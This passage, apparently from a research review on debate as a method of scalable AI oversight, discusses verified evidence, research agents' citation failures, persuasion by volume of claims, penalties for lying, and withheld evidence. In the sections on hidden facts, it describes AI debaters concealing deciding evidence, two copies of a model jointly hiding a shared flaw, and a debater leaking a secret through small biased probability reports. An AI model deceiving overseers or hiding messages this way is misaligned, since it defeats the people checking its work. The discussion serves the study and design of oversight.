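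Khan and colleagues then explained the labels more explicitly and gave the judge advice to consider while reasoning. With the new instructions, the judge's accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the honest debater's were. The judge now relied on the labels, so a faulty label could lead it to decide against the honest debater. Even so, Khan and colleagues report that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to. An overseer can repeat this test on any judge without running new debates.

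The model judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, in both debates and consultancies. Khan and colleagues still kept both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on the quotations.

Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a whole alternative story. They expect useful debates to rely on trusted sources or data, with tools that vary by subject. A debate about physics might draw on experimental results, and one about mathematics might need a simulator.

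Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, requires debaters to support factual claims with something the judge can examine, such as a scientific paper or a program the judge can run. If neither side's evidence is good enough, the judge can stay at 50% confidence even when one side has argued much better. Because the judge's confidence determines the reward, debaters then gain nothing from arguing well without evidence. Many debates end undecided as a result, which Bowman accepts as long as the verdicts judges do reach are right.

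It also matters who applies the label. In the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, the debaters tagged their own evidence and gave a web address for it. The judging criteria included deductions for unsupported claims and misrepresented evidence, but a judge who cannot open the source has little basis for applying these deductions.

### What a matched quotation leaves open

Suppose the first advocate in the bridge dispute quotes the words "the bridge was inspected in June", and software finds them in the county's files. The advocate has not invented the quote, but it could still mislead the judge in several ways.

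| What may be wrong | Example | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation is out of context | The full sentence reads "We cannot confirm that the bridge was inspected in June" | Show the surrounding text | The judge has to read much more |
| The source is genuine but false | A contractor signed the report without visiting the bridge | Trace its provenance: who wrote it, when, and how they knew | Investigation takes time and may not give an answer |
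| The debater made or altered the source | The advocate wrote the report and slipped it into the files | Get an independent copy from someone the debater cannot influence | Someone has to keep such copies, and confidential records may have none |

Reading the text around each quotation quickly adds up. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges saw about 970 characters of quotation, or 3.5% of a story. If that came as ten short quotations, showing 500 characters on each side of every one would add 10,000 characters and bring the total to about 40% of the story. An opponent who has read the story can supply missing context with much less text by quoting the other half of a sentence. The overseer can leave much of this work to the debaters, provided that both have the full text.

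It is harder to rely on an opponent to check provenance, because the opponent may know no more than the judge about how a document was produced. A digital signature or a county seal shows who issued a report, but a contractor can sign a false one. To find out whether anyone visited the bridge, an investigator might have to call the contractor or look at vehicle records. Such checks are worthwhile mainly for the one or two documents that would decide the dispute, and a debate can help by identifying them.

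Copies must also be independent of each other. Ten websites that repeat one press release count as only one source. A program raises a similar problem when a debater offers it as evidence. The judge can run it and see the promised output, but the debater may have written it to print that output regardless of the facts.

The story experiments avoided most of these problems. The experimenters supplied the text, so no debater could alter it, and because it was fiction, the narrator's statements were normally true by definition. A debater could still mislead the judge by quoting out of context, but false or forged sources were rarely an issue. The 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached is therefore little evidence of how well judges would do in debates over documents that may be wrong.

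### How often research agents cite badly

Debaters that draw on the web would work much like today's research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write reports with citations. Several groups have measured how often these citations fail. The agents they tested had no opponent and were not told to deceive anyone, so an overseer might expect errors at these rates even before competition gives debaters a motive to mislead.

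Some of the web pages that AI systems cite probably never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% did not open, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% of all the cited addresses did not open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. Rao and colleagues take the lack of a copy as a sign that the model invented the address. This method can overcount inventions, because the archive does not hold every page that ever existed.

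Invented references also reach published work. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated about 146,000 of them in preprints and journal articles from 2025.

A working link may lead to a page that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, checking whether each link opened, whether the page was about the same topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows five of the models.

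| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column does not show how often the claims were false, since a claim can be true even if the cited page does not mention it. Onweller and colleagues also used a strict test, in which an AI model compared each claim with the cited page and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some of the failures may be sentences that the citation was never meant to cover.

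*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a lower failure rate for biomedical questions. One AI judge found that 15.9% of citations with a real identifier pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, and another found 10.6%. Both judges read only the title and abstract, and they had a separate category for partial support. The two studies differ too much in their standards and subjects to give a precise estimate, but both found many failures that checking whether the source exists would miss.

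Longer searches made the problem worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make, from 2 to 150. The share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their links still opened and were on topic more than 92% of the time. An overseer who gives debaters more time to search may therefore receive more citations that look sound but don't support the debaters' claims.

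Some research agents rarely invent sources. *BizSage* (2026), which describes an agent for business research, reports that the agent invented none of its 894 citations, while two competing agents invented five and two. But about 40% of one competitor's valid citations came from unrelated fields. The agent's developers ran this comparison themselves, and newer models have replaced many of those in the other studies, so an overseer should measure the error rate of the debaters it plans to use.

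### More claims than anyone can check

The number of claims can also overwhelm a judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy questions. The people included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

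Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this advantage to the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted the AI systems to human speed and message length, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Across all groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

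Listeners were poor at noticing errors. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false. Some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

An earlier study led by Hackenburg found that the most persuasive models and instructions also produced less accurate claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer persuasive chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message, and 95.7% of its claims scored above the accuracy threshold. AI systems therefore do not need falsehoods to persuade people, but a listener cannot tell from the conversation whether the system is an accurate one.

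None of these listeners heard an opponent, so they were closer to judging a consultancy than a debate. An opponent can correct false claims, but refuting a claim may take more words than making it. Suppose each side has 150 words. One debater makes ten false claims of 15 words each, and the other needs 50 words to quote the text and refute one, so the honest debater refutes three and leaves seven unanswered. The liar is then ahead if the judge counts unrefuted claims, but a single refutation is enough to discredit the liar if the judge stops trusting a debater after one proven lie.

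Word limits keep this problem manageable. Khan and colleagues tested speeches of about 100, 200 and 300 words, found that their model judge favoured the longer ones, and then introduced strict limits. An overseer could also limit the number of factual claims, or have the judge disregard any claim without a source.

Even when all the evidence is genuine, its presentation can change the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The debaters could use only facts from the story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as trust in technical language, while keeping the evidence almost the same. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was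 right or wrong. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary speeches may have less effect.

Participants who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But those who cited physical evidence may simply have been better judges, or had easier stories. Liu and colleagues propose checklists that direct judges to the evidence and the logic, but have not tested whether the checklists help.

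### Penalties for lies and mistakes

A penalty for lies that the overseer uncovers after the verdict deters them only if it is large enough. To see how large it must be, let

- *g* be what a debater expects to gain from replacing an honest claim with a lie;
- *c* be the chance that the overseer checks the claim;
- *d* be the chance that a lie fails the check;
- *m* be the chance that an honest claim fails it, because of a mistake by the debater or the checker;
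- *L* be the penalty for a failed claim.

A lie costs *cdL* on average, and an honest claim costs *cmL*. Lying does not pay if

*c*(*d* − *m*)*L* > *g*.

Suppose winning is worth 1 and a lie raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, so *g* is 0.2. If the overseer checks one claim in ten, and the check fails 90% of lies and 10% of honest claims, the penalty for failing a check must be more than 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1)) = 2.5 to deter lying. But an honest debater who makes 20 claims would expect to lose 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.5 in penalties, or half the value of a win.

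An honest debater can reduce this loss by making fewer claims or vaguer ones, for example by saying that the inspection took place "in the summer" instead of on 14 June. Either leaves the judge less to check. The overseer could instead check more claims and use a smaller penalty, but this takes more work. If honest claims fail checks as often as lies do, no penalty will deter lying.

Separating mistakes from inventions therefore helps. In Rao and colleagues' study, 10.1% of the addresses that OpenAI's deep research agent cited were dead, but only 3.5% were dead and had no archived copy, which suggests that the agent invented them. A rule that penalised every dead link would also punish the agent for the other 6.6%, which had once existed. Similarly, an overseer could penalise only the quotations that bear no resemblance to the text. Quotations that are slightly wrong should still not count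 as evidence, because a liar can reverse the meaning of a sentence by removing "not".

Debaters can fix some honest mistakes before the judge sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tested their links and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors. In a preliminary test, a smaller model kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. A dishonest debater who can test evidence in advance can also keep trying until something misleading passes.

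Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' wrong verdicts and found that unverified quotations from the honest side had contributed to none of those in debates and 3% of those in consultancies. But copying a sentence from a story is easy, and the citation studies show that reporting accurately what a web page says is much harder. A severe penalty that suits quoting from a story could silence honest debaters who have to report what a web page says.

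## When a debater keeps back a fact

A debater can mislead a judge by leaving out the fact that would decide the dispute. Software that matches quotations to a source cannot catch this, because every quotation the debater shows is genuine. The main remedy is an opponent who knows the missing fact and has a reason to reveal it.

In their experiments with hidden stories, Michael and colleagues read every session between people that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In another 20%, the consultant was defending the right answer but did not show important evidence for it. Each consultant defended only one answer, so these cases do not overlap, and missing evidence contributed to 72% of the failed consultancies. In 46%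 of the failed debates, the honest side neglected important evidence.

Judges also made fewer errors in debates, so the difference is larger as a share of all sessions than in these percentages, at about 18 of 96 consultancies (19%) and 11 of 154 debates (7%). The counts are small, and the researchers assigned the causes by hand.

A dishonest consultant hid evidence on purpose, and the judge could bring it out only through careful questioning, which sometimes worked. In a debate, the honest debater wants to show the evidence and leaves it out only by overlooking it or misjudging its importance. Michael and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve, and expect consultants to get better at hiding evidence, especially in larger bodies of text.

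### Reading silence as bad news

The economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can show or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman conceals, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

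Suppose every used car has a certificate grading it from 1 to 10, all grades are equally common, and a seller can hide the certificate but not alter it. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would expect a grade of 5.5 on average, so sellers with a 6 or more would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has between 1 and 5, which averages 3, and sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average among silent sellers would fall to 2, then to 1.5, until buyers took silence to mean a grade of 1, a process economists call unravelling.

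Milgrom's unravelling argument assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each piece of data. A judge who cannot read the story cannot verify that statement when a lone consultant makes it. If unravelling did work on a lone consultant, the judge could ask for the deciding passage, treat a refusal as proof that the passage favours the other answer, and do without an opposing debater.

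Limited space also weakens the inference. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data from a larger set. The seller shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues tested a model in which a sender picks genuine evidence from a larger pool, and their experiment confirmed the model's main qualitative predictions. Debaters in the story experiments also had to be selective. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote 250 characters per round from stories that averaged 27,700 characters, so a judge could infer little from the absence of any one sentence.

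Silence is also ambiguous when a party may have nothing to show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studied why company managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price. Later economists built on the idea that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or does not know. Suppose half of the car sellers never received a certificate and cannot prove it. Sellers with grades of 1 to 4 can now hide among them, and buyers expect a grade of about 4.6 from any silent seller. Sellers with a 5 or more still show their certificates, but the unravelling stops at 5.

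The more evidence a judge expects a party to have, the more suspicious the judge should be of gaps in what the party shows. Rappoport (2025) formalizes this relationship in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*. An overseer should therefore tell the judge which files each debater received.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Michael and colleagues gave their judges such feedback by telling them the right answer after every debate. In practice, overseers often will not learn the right answer, so they may be slower to become suspicious of a debater's silence.

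### An opponent who may or may not have the proof

When a debater withholds a fact, an opponent may supply it, so the judge does not have to guess it from the debater's silence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing parties. Competition does not generally make up for a decision maker's naivety or lack of information, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition for full disclosure in that model is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

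A debate between two fixed answers meets this condition as far as the verdict is concerned, because one debater always benefits if the judge learns which answer is right. That debater must also have the evidence, realise that it matters, and be able to show that it is genuine.

Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.5. If it is false, a document exists that proves it false, and the opponent has that document with probability *r*. The judge believes the claim unless the opponent produces the proof. The judge is then right about every true claim and about a fraction *r* of the false ones, so

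accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5*r*.

If the opponent has the proof 80% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time. If the opponent has it only 20% of the time, accuracy is 60%, not much better than guessing.

The value of *r* also determines how much a judge should trust an unrefuted claim. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a claim is true is 1/(2 − *r*), which is 83% when *r* is 0.8 and 56% when *r* is 0.2. The transcripts may look identical in both cases, so a judge who does not know how well informed the opponent is cannot tell them apart.

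Now suppose that the proponent also has the proof in 90% of the cases where the claim is false, independently of whether the opponent does. A rule requires debaters to hand over evidence against their own side, and it works half the time. The proponent then supplies the proof in 45% of those cases. When *r* is 0.2, the judge gets no proof from either side in 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% of them, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 78%.

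| | No opponent | Opponent has proof 20% of the time | Opponent has proof 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure rule | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Rule that works half the time | 72.5% | 78% | 94.5% |

The rule adds 18 percentage points when the opponent is badly informed and 4.5 when the opponent is well informed. The rule alone helps the judge more than a badly informed opponent does.

In debates about a hidden story, both debaters have the whole text. They can still miss the deciding sentence, as honest debaters sometimes did in Khan and colleagues' experiments, so *r* is less than 1.

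### Costs of showing and hiding evidence

Adding an opponent can also change what the other side reveals. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) analyses parties who may each have one piece of genuine evidence, which they can show or hide. The judge cannot tell whether a silent party has any. If showing and hiding are both free, each party behaves exactly as it would alone.

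Suppose hiding evidence is risky because an auditor or whistleblower might expose it later. A party then hides a fact only if revealing it, rather than staying silent, would lower the judge's opinion of its case by enough to justify the risk. Evidence from a second party tends to move the judge's opinion towards the truth, so the first party gains less by hiding the fact. Each party therefore reveals more when the other does.

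The effect reverses if showing evidence is burdensome. A party takes on that burden only when the judge would otherwise think worse of its case than the fact warrants. If the other party's evidence is likely to correct the judge anyway, the first party has less reason to show its own, so it reveals less. Kartik and colleagues find that adding a party with opposing interests can even leave the judge worse off.

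A strict word limit discourages debaters from showing evidence, because quoting a passage leaves less room for argument. Penalties for concealment encourage them to show it, which should make an opponent more useful. These effects may differ when debaters have read the same story and so have the same evidence, because this model assumes that each party's evidence is separate from the other's.

### Do two copies of one model gain anything from debating?

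Researchers often have a model debate a copy of itself, which keeps the sides evenly matched. Young (2026) argues in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that such a debate has no advantage over using the model alone.

Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in an abstract space, and the ideal answer as one particular direction. A model can give a better answer if its knowledge covers more of that direction. Let *K* be the score of the better model's best answer, where 1 is the maximum, and let *η* measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. Pooling their knowledge raises the score by

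Δ = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

The formula comes from Pythagoras' theorem, because *η* measures only knowledge at right angles to what the better model already knows. If *K* is 0.8 and *η* is 0.1, the gain is √0.65 − 0.8, or about 0.006, which would hardly justify running a second model. If *η* is 0.6, the gain is √1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Six times as much private knowledge produces about 32 times the gain. Two identical models have no private knowledge, so *η* and the gain are both zero.

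The story experiments seem to contradict this. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges started out guessing and were right 78% of the time after two copies of GPT-4 debated. Khan and colleagues' model judge improved about as much. In both experiments, the two debaters had the same training and had read the same text.

But Young's formula measures a different gain from the one in the story experiments. It compares a debate with the best answer one model can give, and it assumes a judge who can score any answer perfectly. The judges in the story experiments could not do that. They improved because the debaters passed facts on to them, which did not require the debaters to learn anything from each other.

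Comparing debate with a single expert is a closer test, but the results are mixed. Debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 argued in Michael and colleagues' experiment, but it did much better in Khan and colleagues'. The consultants in both experiments had to defend a wrong answer half the time, however, while Young has in mind a single model trying to give its best answer. Open consultancy is more like that. It led to more correct verdicts than open debate in the Google DeepMind experiments with a hidden article, which is consistent with Young's argument.

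The argument therefore applies to a model that shares what it knows and has little bearing on one that may hide facts. Similarity between the debaters is useful against hiding. A copy with the same files probably has whatever the proponent is keeping back, so *r* is high. A model with different training may contribute facts the proponent never had, but may not know the ones the proponent is hiding. An overseer could try to get both benefits by giving the same files to two models with different background knowledge. This might also reduce the risk that both overlook the same sentence, though Young cites evidence from Goel and colleagues that leading models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

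Young also considers debaters who hold back what they know. If each one reveals only a fraction *γ* of the most useful thing it could reveal in a round, the number of rounds needed can grow in proportion to 1/*γ*. If *γ* is zero, the debaters never reveal the useful knowledge.

Competition can encourage debaters to hold back facts when the best answer requires knowledge from both sides. In Young's example, the answer scores *R* if both debaters contribute, *P* if both hold back, and less than *P* if only one contributes. Each debater's reward is this score, plus a bonus *λ* if it holds back to protect its own position. Both contribute only if *λ* is less than *R* − *P*. If *R* is 1 and *P* is 0.7, any bonus above 0.3 makes both hold back, although the answer would be better if both contributed.

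### Facts that neither side wants to show

Debaters with opposite interests in the verdict may both prefer to leave out the same fact. Suppose the first advocate in the bridge dispute shows the signature page of a genuine inspection report, and another page describes a crack in one of the supports. The advocate has already won with the signature page and gains nothing by showing the other one. The opponent gains nothing by showing it either, because it would only confirm that somebody inspected the bridge. The judge correctly decides that the inspection took place but never hears about the crack.

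An overseer can reduce this risk by asking a broader question, such as whether the bridge is safe, and by letting the judge reject both answers. If the judge must choose between two wrong answers, a debater may have little reason to point out that both are wrong. Michael and colleagues found that 13% of the debates with wrong verdicts involved a defective question, either one with a false premise or one whose official answer was plainly wrong.

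Debaters may also share an aim other than winning, such as concealing a flaw they both have. If they cared only about the verdict, they would gain nothing by cooperating. But suppose each values a win at 1 and keeping a fact hidden at *h*. A debater who could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90% by revealing the fact will still keep quiet if *h* is above 0.4. The debaters do not need to communicate, because each has its own reason to stay silent. The judge sees nothing unusual in the transcript. Two copies of one model seem especially likely to share such an aim.

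A debater can even pursue another aim while telling the truth and winning. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants the judge to think neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater argues that the bridge is unsafe using only accurate evidence that also points to neglect. The verdict is right, and the opponent has no reason to object to a hint that does not affect it. Holland and colleagues also cite work by Hu and colleagues on groups of language models that manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims.

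The mathematical analysis uses a cross-examination protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, in which the verifier tolerates small errors in the probabilities that one debater reports. That debater can shift every probability slightly up or down, depending on a secret it wants to convey. If the shift is small enough, the debater's chance of winning barely changes. The guaranteed amount of leaked information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, so 400 small shifts can convey as much as 100 shifts twice the size.

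As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a steady bias remains. The smallest bias that the check reliably detects is proportional to 1/√*W*, so averaging over 100 steps can reveal a bias one tenth the size of the smallest detectable in a single step. Under this rule, an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose bias exceeds the limit wins less than 1% of the time.

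But the average must cover more than 256 steps for the guarantee to extend to the small biases that had barely affected the debater's chances, and longer averages mean more work for the verifier. The guarantee also depends on having numerical reports to average. In an ordinary debate, the overseer would need another way to notice that a debater's examples all lean in the same direction.

### True evidence in the wrong proportions

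When a dispute depends on the balance of many small pieces of evidence, each side can mislead by presenting only the pieces that favor it. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) study a judge who averages the evidence presented by two opposing advocates, without accounting for how they selected it.

Suppose each advocate controls 100 studies of a policy. In each set, 20 studies put the effect at 9 and 80 put it at 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while the other wants a low estimate and shows only 4s. If both show the same number of studies, the judge averages them and gets 6.5. Every study is genuine and both sides had equal time, but the judge's estimate is too high because 9s make up half of the studies shown and only a fifth of the total.

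Cao and Sun correct this by reserving space for each study in advance and leaving that space empty if the advocate withholds the study. The judge then sees 20 nines from one side and 80 fours from the other, which average 5. If the advocates could give unused space to their favourite studies, the estimate would return to 6.5.

Debates usually let each side use its word limit as it likes, which resembles the arrangement that goes wrong. An overseer could give each study a fixed space without forcing anyone to disclose anything, but would need a list of the studies before the results were known and would have to stop advocates from adding, splitting or replacing entries. The method works best with large collections of studies, and equal space is certain to give the right average only if both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. It doesn't help when a single hidden document would decide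 the dispute.

### Letting the experts agree

Competition can lead debaters to hold back facts, so an overseer might ask them to cooperate instead. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models start with different answers and look for the claim or step that explains why they disagree. In each round, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. When they agree or run out of rounds, a weaker model gives the final answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, the weaker model was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

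The method helps a weak judge by leaving it fewer disputes to settle. Suppose the experts agree on the right answer in 50 of 100 disputes, agree on the wrong one in 20, and disagree in 30. If the judge accepts every agreed answer and is right about 60% of the others, it gets 50 + 18 = 68 right. It would get 60 right if it had to settle all 100 itself. But in the 20 disputes where the experts agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, the judge has no sign of the error.

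Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they consider debate and their own cooperative method similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. Cooperation may be more vulnerable when the problem is a withheld fact. A dishonest expert can show only the favourable evidence and persuade an honest colleague who lacks the proof, leaving nobody to object. A debater with a fixed side would keep looking for the proof. But honest experts who cooperate can volunteer facts that a debater would keep back. The experiment measures neither effect, because it tested honest disagreement on expert questions and did not hide a text from the judge.

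### Disclosure duties and adverse inference

Courts deal with hidden evidence partly by requiring parties to hand it over. In the United States, for example, prosecutors must give the defence important evidence that favours the accused. Courts may also draw an adverse inference, concluding that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. An overseer could apply either rule to AI debaters, but each works only under certain conditions.

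To enforce a duty to disclose, the overseer must be able to find out what information a debater had. Kartik and colleagues mention that American regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. The regulators could do this because they learned of the claims. The overseer's software can record every file and search result an AI debater receives, which is more than a court usually knows about a lawyer. The record would not include facts the model learned in training.

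The duty to disclose must also specify what to hand over. A debater told to disclose everything relevant can bury the line that settles the dispute in thousands of pages, and one told to disclose only what is important can withhold that line by judging it unimportant. A more workable rule might require each debater to present the three strongest passages against its own side. Someone who later reads the full record can check whether the debater left out a stronger passage.

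As with lies, the penalty for hiding a fact has to be large if audits catch few cases. But an overseer should be careful with such a penalty, because honest debaters in the story experiments often left out evidence that would have helped them. Omissions that hurt the debater's own side are probably mistakes, so the overseer could penalize only omissions that helped the debater.

Adverse inference requires a document that would exist whichever side is right. Suppose the county keeps a log of every bridge it inspected last year, and an advocate arguing that a particular bridge was inspected has the log with probability *p*. If the log lists the bridge, an advocate who has it will show it. If the advocate shows nothing, and both answers were equally likely at the start, the probability that nobody inspected the bridge is 1/(2 − *p*), which is 91% when *p* is 0.9 and 56% when *p* is 0.2. A judge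 who rejects the claim whenever the advocate doesn't show the log will be right 95% of the time when *p* is 0.9, even without an opponent.

The inference would not work if the document existed only when the claim was false, as in the calculation with *r*. An honest advocate would then have nothing to show, so silence would not distinguish a true claim from a false one. The judge also has to know that the log exists, that the advocate probably has it, and that no word limit or privacy rule kept the advocate from disclosing it. Even when *p* is 0.9, the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, because in those cases the honest advocate does not have the log.

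Opponents have a reason to allege concealment whether or not it happened. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi study trials in which one party cross-examines the other to persuade the court that it withheld relevant information. They find that such cross-examination makes verdicts worse unless the court has appropriate safeguards. As a safeguard in an AI debate, the overseer could require the accuser to name a specific file that the other side received.

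When the files are not confidential, the overseer can avoid many of these difficulties by giving the opponent everything the proponent has. In the calculation with a badly informed opponent, the opponent would then have the proof in at least 90% of the cases where the claim is false. If the opponent recognises the proof, the judge would be right at least 95% of the time, compared with 78% under a disclosure duty that works half the time. If neither side has the record, shared files and disclosure duties cannot produce it, and someone else has to find it, as judges do in legal systems where the court leads the investigation.

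## Getting facts that neither debater supplies

In the bridge dispute, neither advocate has the inspection report, and further argument will not produce it. Someone has to go to the county office, read the file and report what is in it. The debate is still useful, mainly because that person can use it to decide where to look.

Most debate experiments do not let anyone check facts outside the debate. In one version of the mathematics training that Kenton and colleagues ran, the judge model reads only the solution and is told that nobody has code execution, search or a calculator. The judge must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the writer might cite results that do not exist. This rule suits mathematics, where the writer can include the proof. But an advocate cannot prove by argument alone that somebody inspected a bridge, so the same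 rule would reject such claims whether they were true or false.

A procedure for disputes about the world could have five steps:

1. Each debater names the fact its case rests on and the finding that would refute it.
2. The judge chooses which of these facts to check.
3. Someone other than the debaters makes the check.
4. Both debaters see the result and may reply to it.
5. The judge decides, or declares that the answer is still unknown.

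Researchers have tested some of these steps separately. The evidence for combining them in this order is indirect, and much of it comes from failures that occurred when a step was missing.

### Naming the deciding fact

Most of the facts in a case would not settle it. The first advocate relied on the twelve-month rule, the budget and the engineer's record. A judge who confirmed all three would still not know whether the inspection took place, because all three could be true even if it didn't. A signed report could help settle it, because the county's files should contain one if somebody inspected the bridge and should not if nobody did.

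Asking an advocate what finding would refute its claim makes the check harder to evade. The advocate might say that a report would prove the inspection took place but that an empty file would prove nothing, because contractors often file late. That may be true, but the advocate should then name another place to look, such as the contractor's own records, because a check can test the claim only if some possible finding would count against it.

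The debaters should also predict what the checker will find. If they predict the same thing, the check will not help the judge decide between them. If an opponent accepts that a fact is true but denies that it matters, the judge can skip the check and listen to the argument about relevance, which a debate is better suited to settle.

Irving and colleagues suggested a similar way to narrow a large body of evidence. One side summarises all of it, and the other may challenge any part of the summary, until the debate reaches a single consideration. They note that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in the prime-counting game, but may not give the right answer otherwise. Suppose the evidence that an inspection took place consists of five weak clues, such as a parked van and a half-remembered lane closure. Each could have another explanation,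 but all five together would be a strange coincidence if there had been no inspection. Checking one clue does little to settle the dispute, so the overseer has to check several or find a better document.

### How few checks can be enough

In theory, a judge needs very few facts beyond those the debaters supply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no entries) that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They put it at around 20 for a record of a million bits, however much computation it would take to answer the question.

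The judge cannot manage with many fewer bits. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach at most 2*ˡ* different bits of the record. If every one of the record's *n* bits could change the answer, the judge must be able to reach them all, so *ℓ* must be at least log₂ *n*, or about 20 for a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three.

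Suppose one debater claims that a program passed all of its 1,024 tests, and the other names one that failed. The judge needs 10 bits to identify that test and one more to look up its result, 11 in total.

Most of the bits therefore give the location of an entry, and the judge reads only that entry. This would save a human overseer a great deal of time, but the verdict then depends on one reading. The theorems assume that the judge can read any entry without error. If the judge misreads the deciding entry 10% of the time, 10% of the verdicts will be wrong. Taking the majority of three readings would cut this to 2.8% if the errors are independent, but the same model may make the same mistake in all three.

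Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need so few checks. Their theory also covers only existing entries. If nobody recorded whether the contractor visited the bridge, someone has to look for new evidence, such as fresh paint marks on the supports.

### When a few checks made the judge worse

In an April 2026 experiment, judges made more mistakes with a few imperfect fact checks than with none. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three invented continents, including their states, politics and history, so that no judge could know the answers beforehand. Each of the 106 questions required several facts from a description and left some room for doubt. One was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy compared with its rival's. Every question came with a right answer, a plausible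 wrong answer and material for arguing each.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, read the description and debated for three rounds. They held three debates on each question, or 318 in all. The judge was either a third copy of the same model or a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and it did not see the description. It could make a fixed number of checks, each time asking whether the description supported a statement from the debate. Another copy of the larger model, which had the description, answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter varied the number of checks but gave the judges the same debates.

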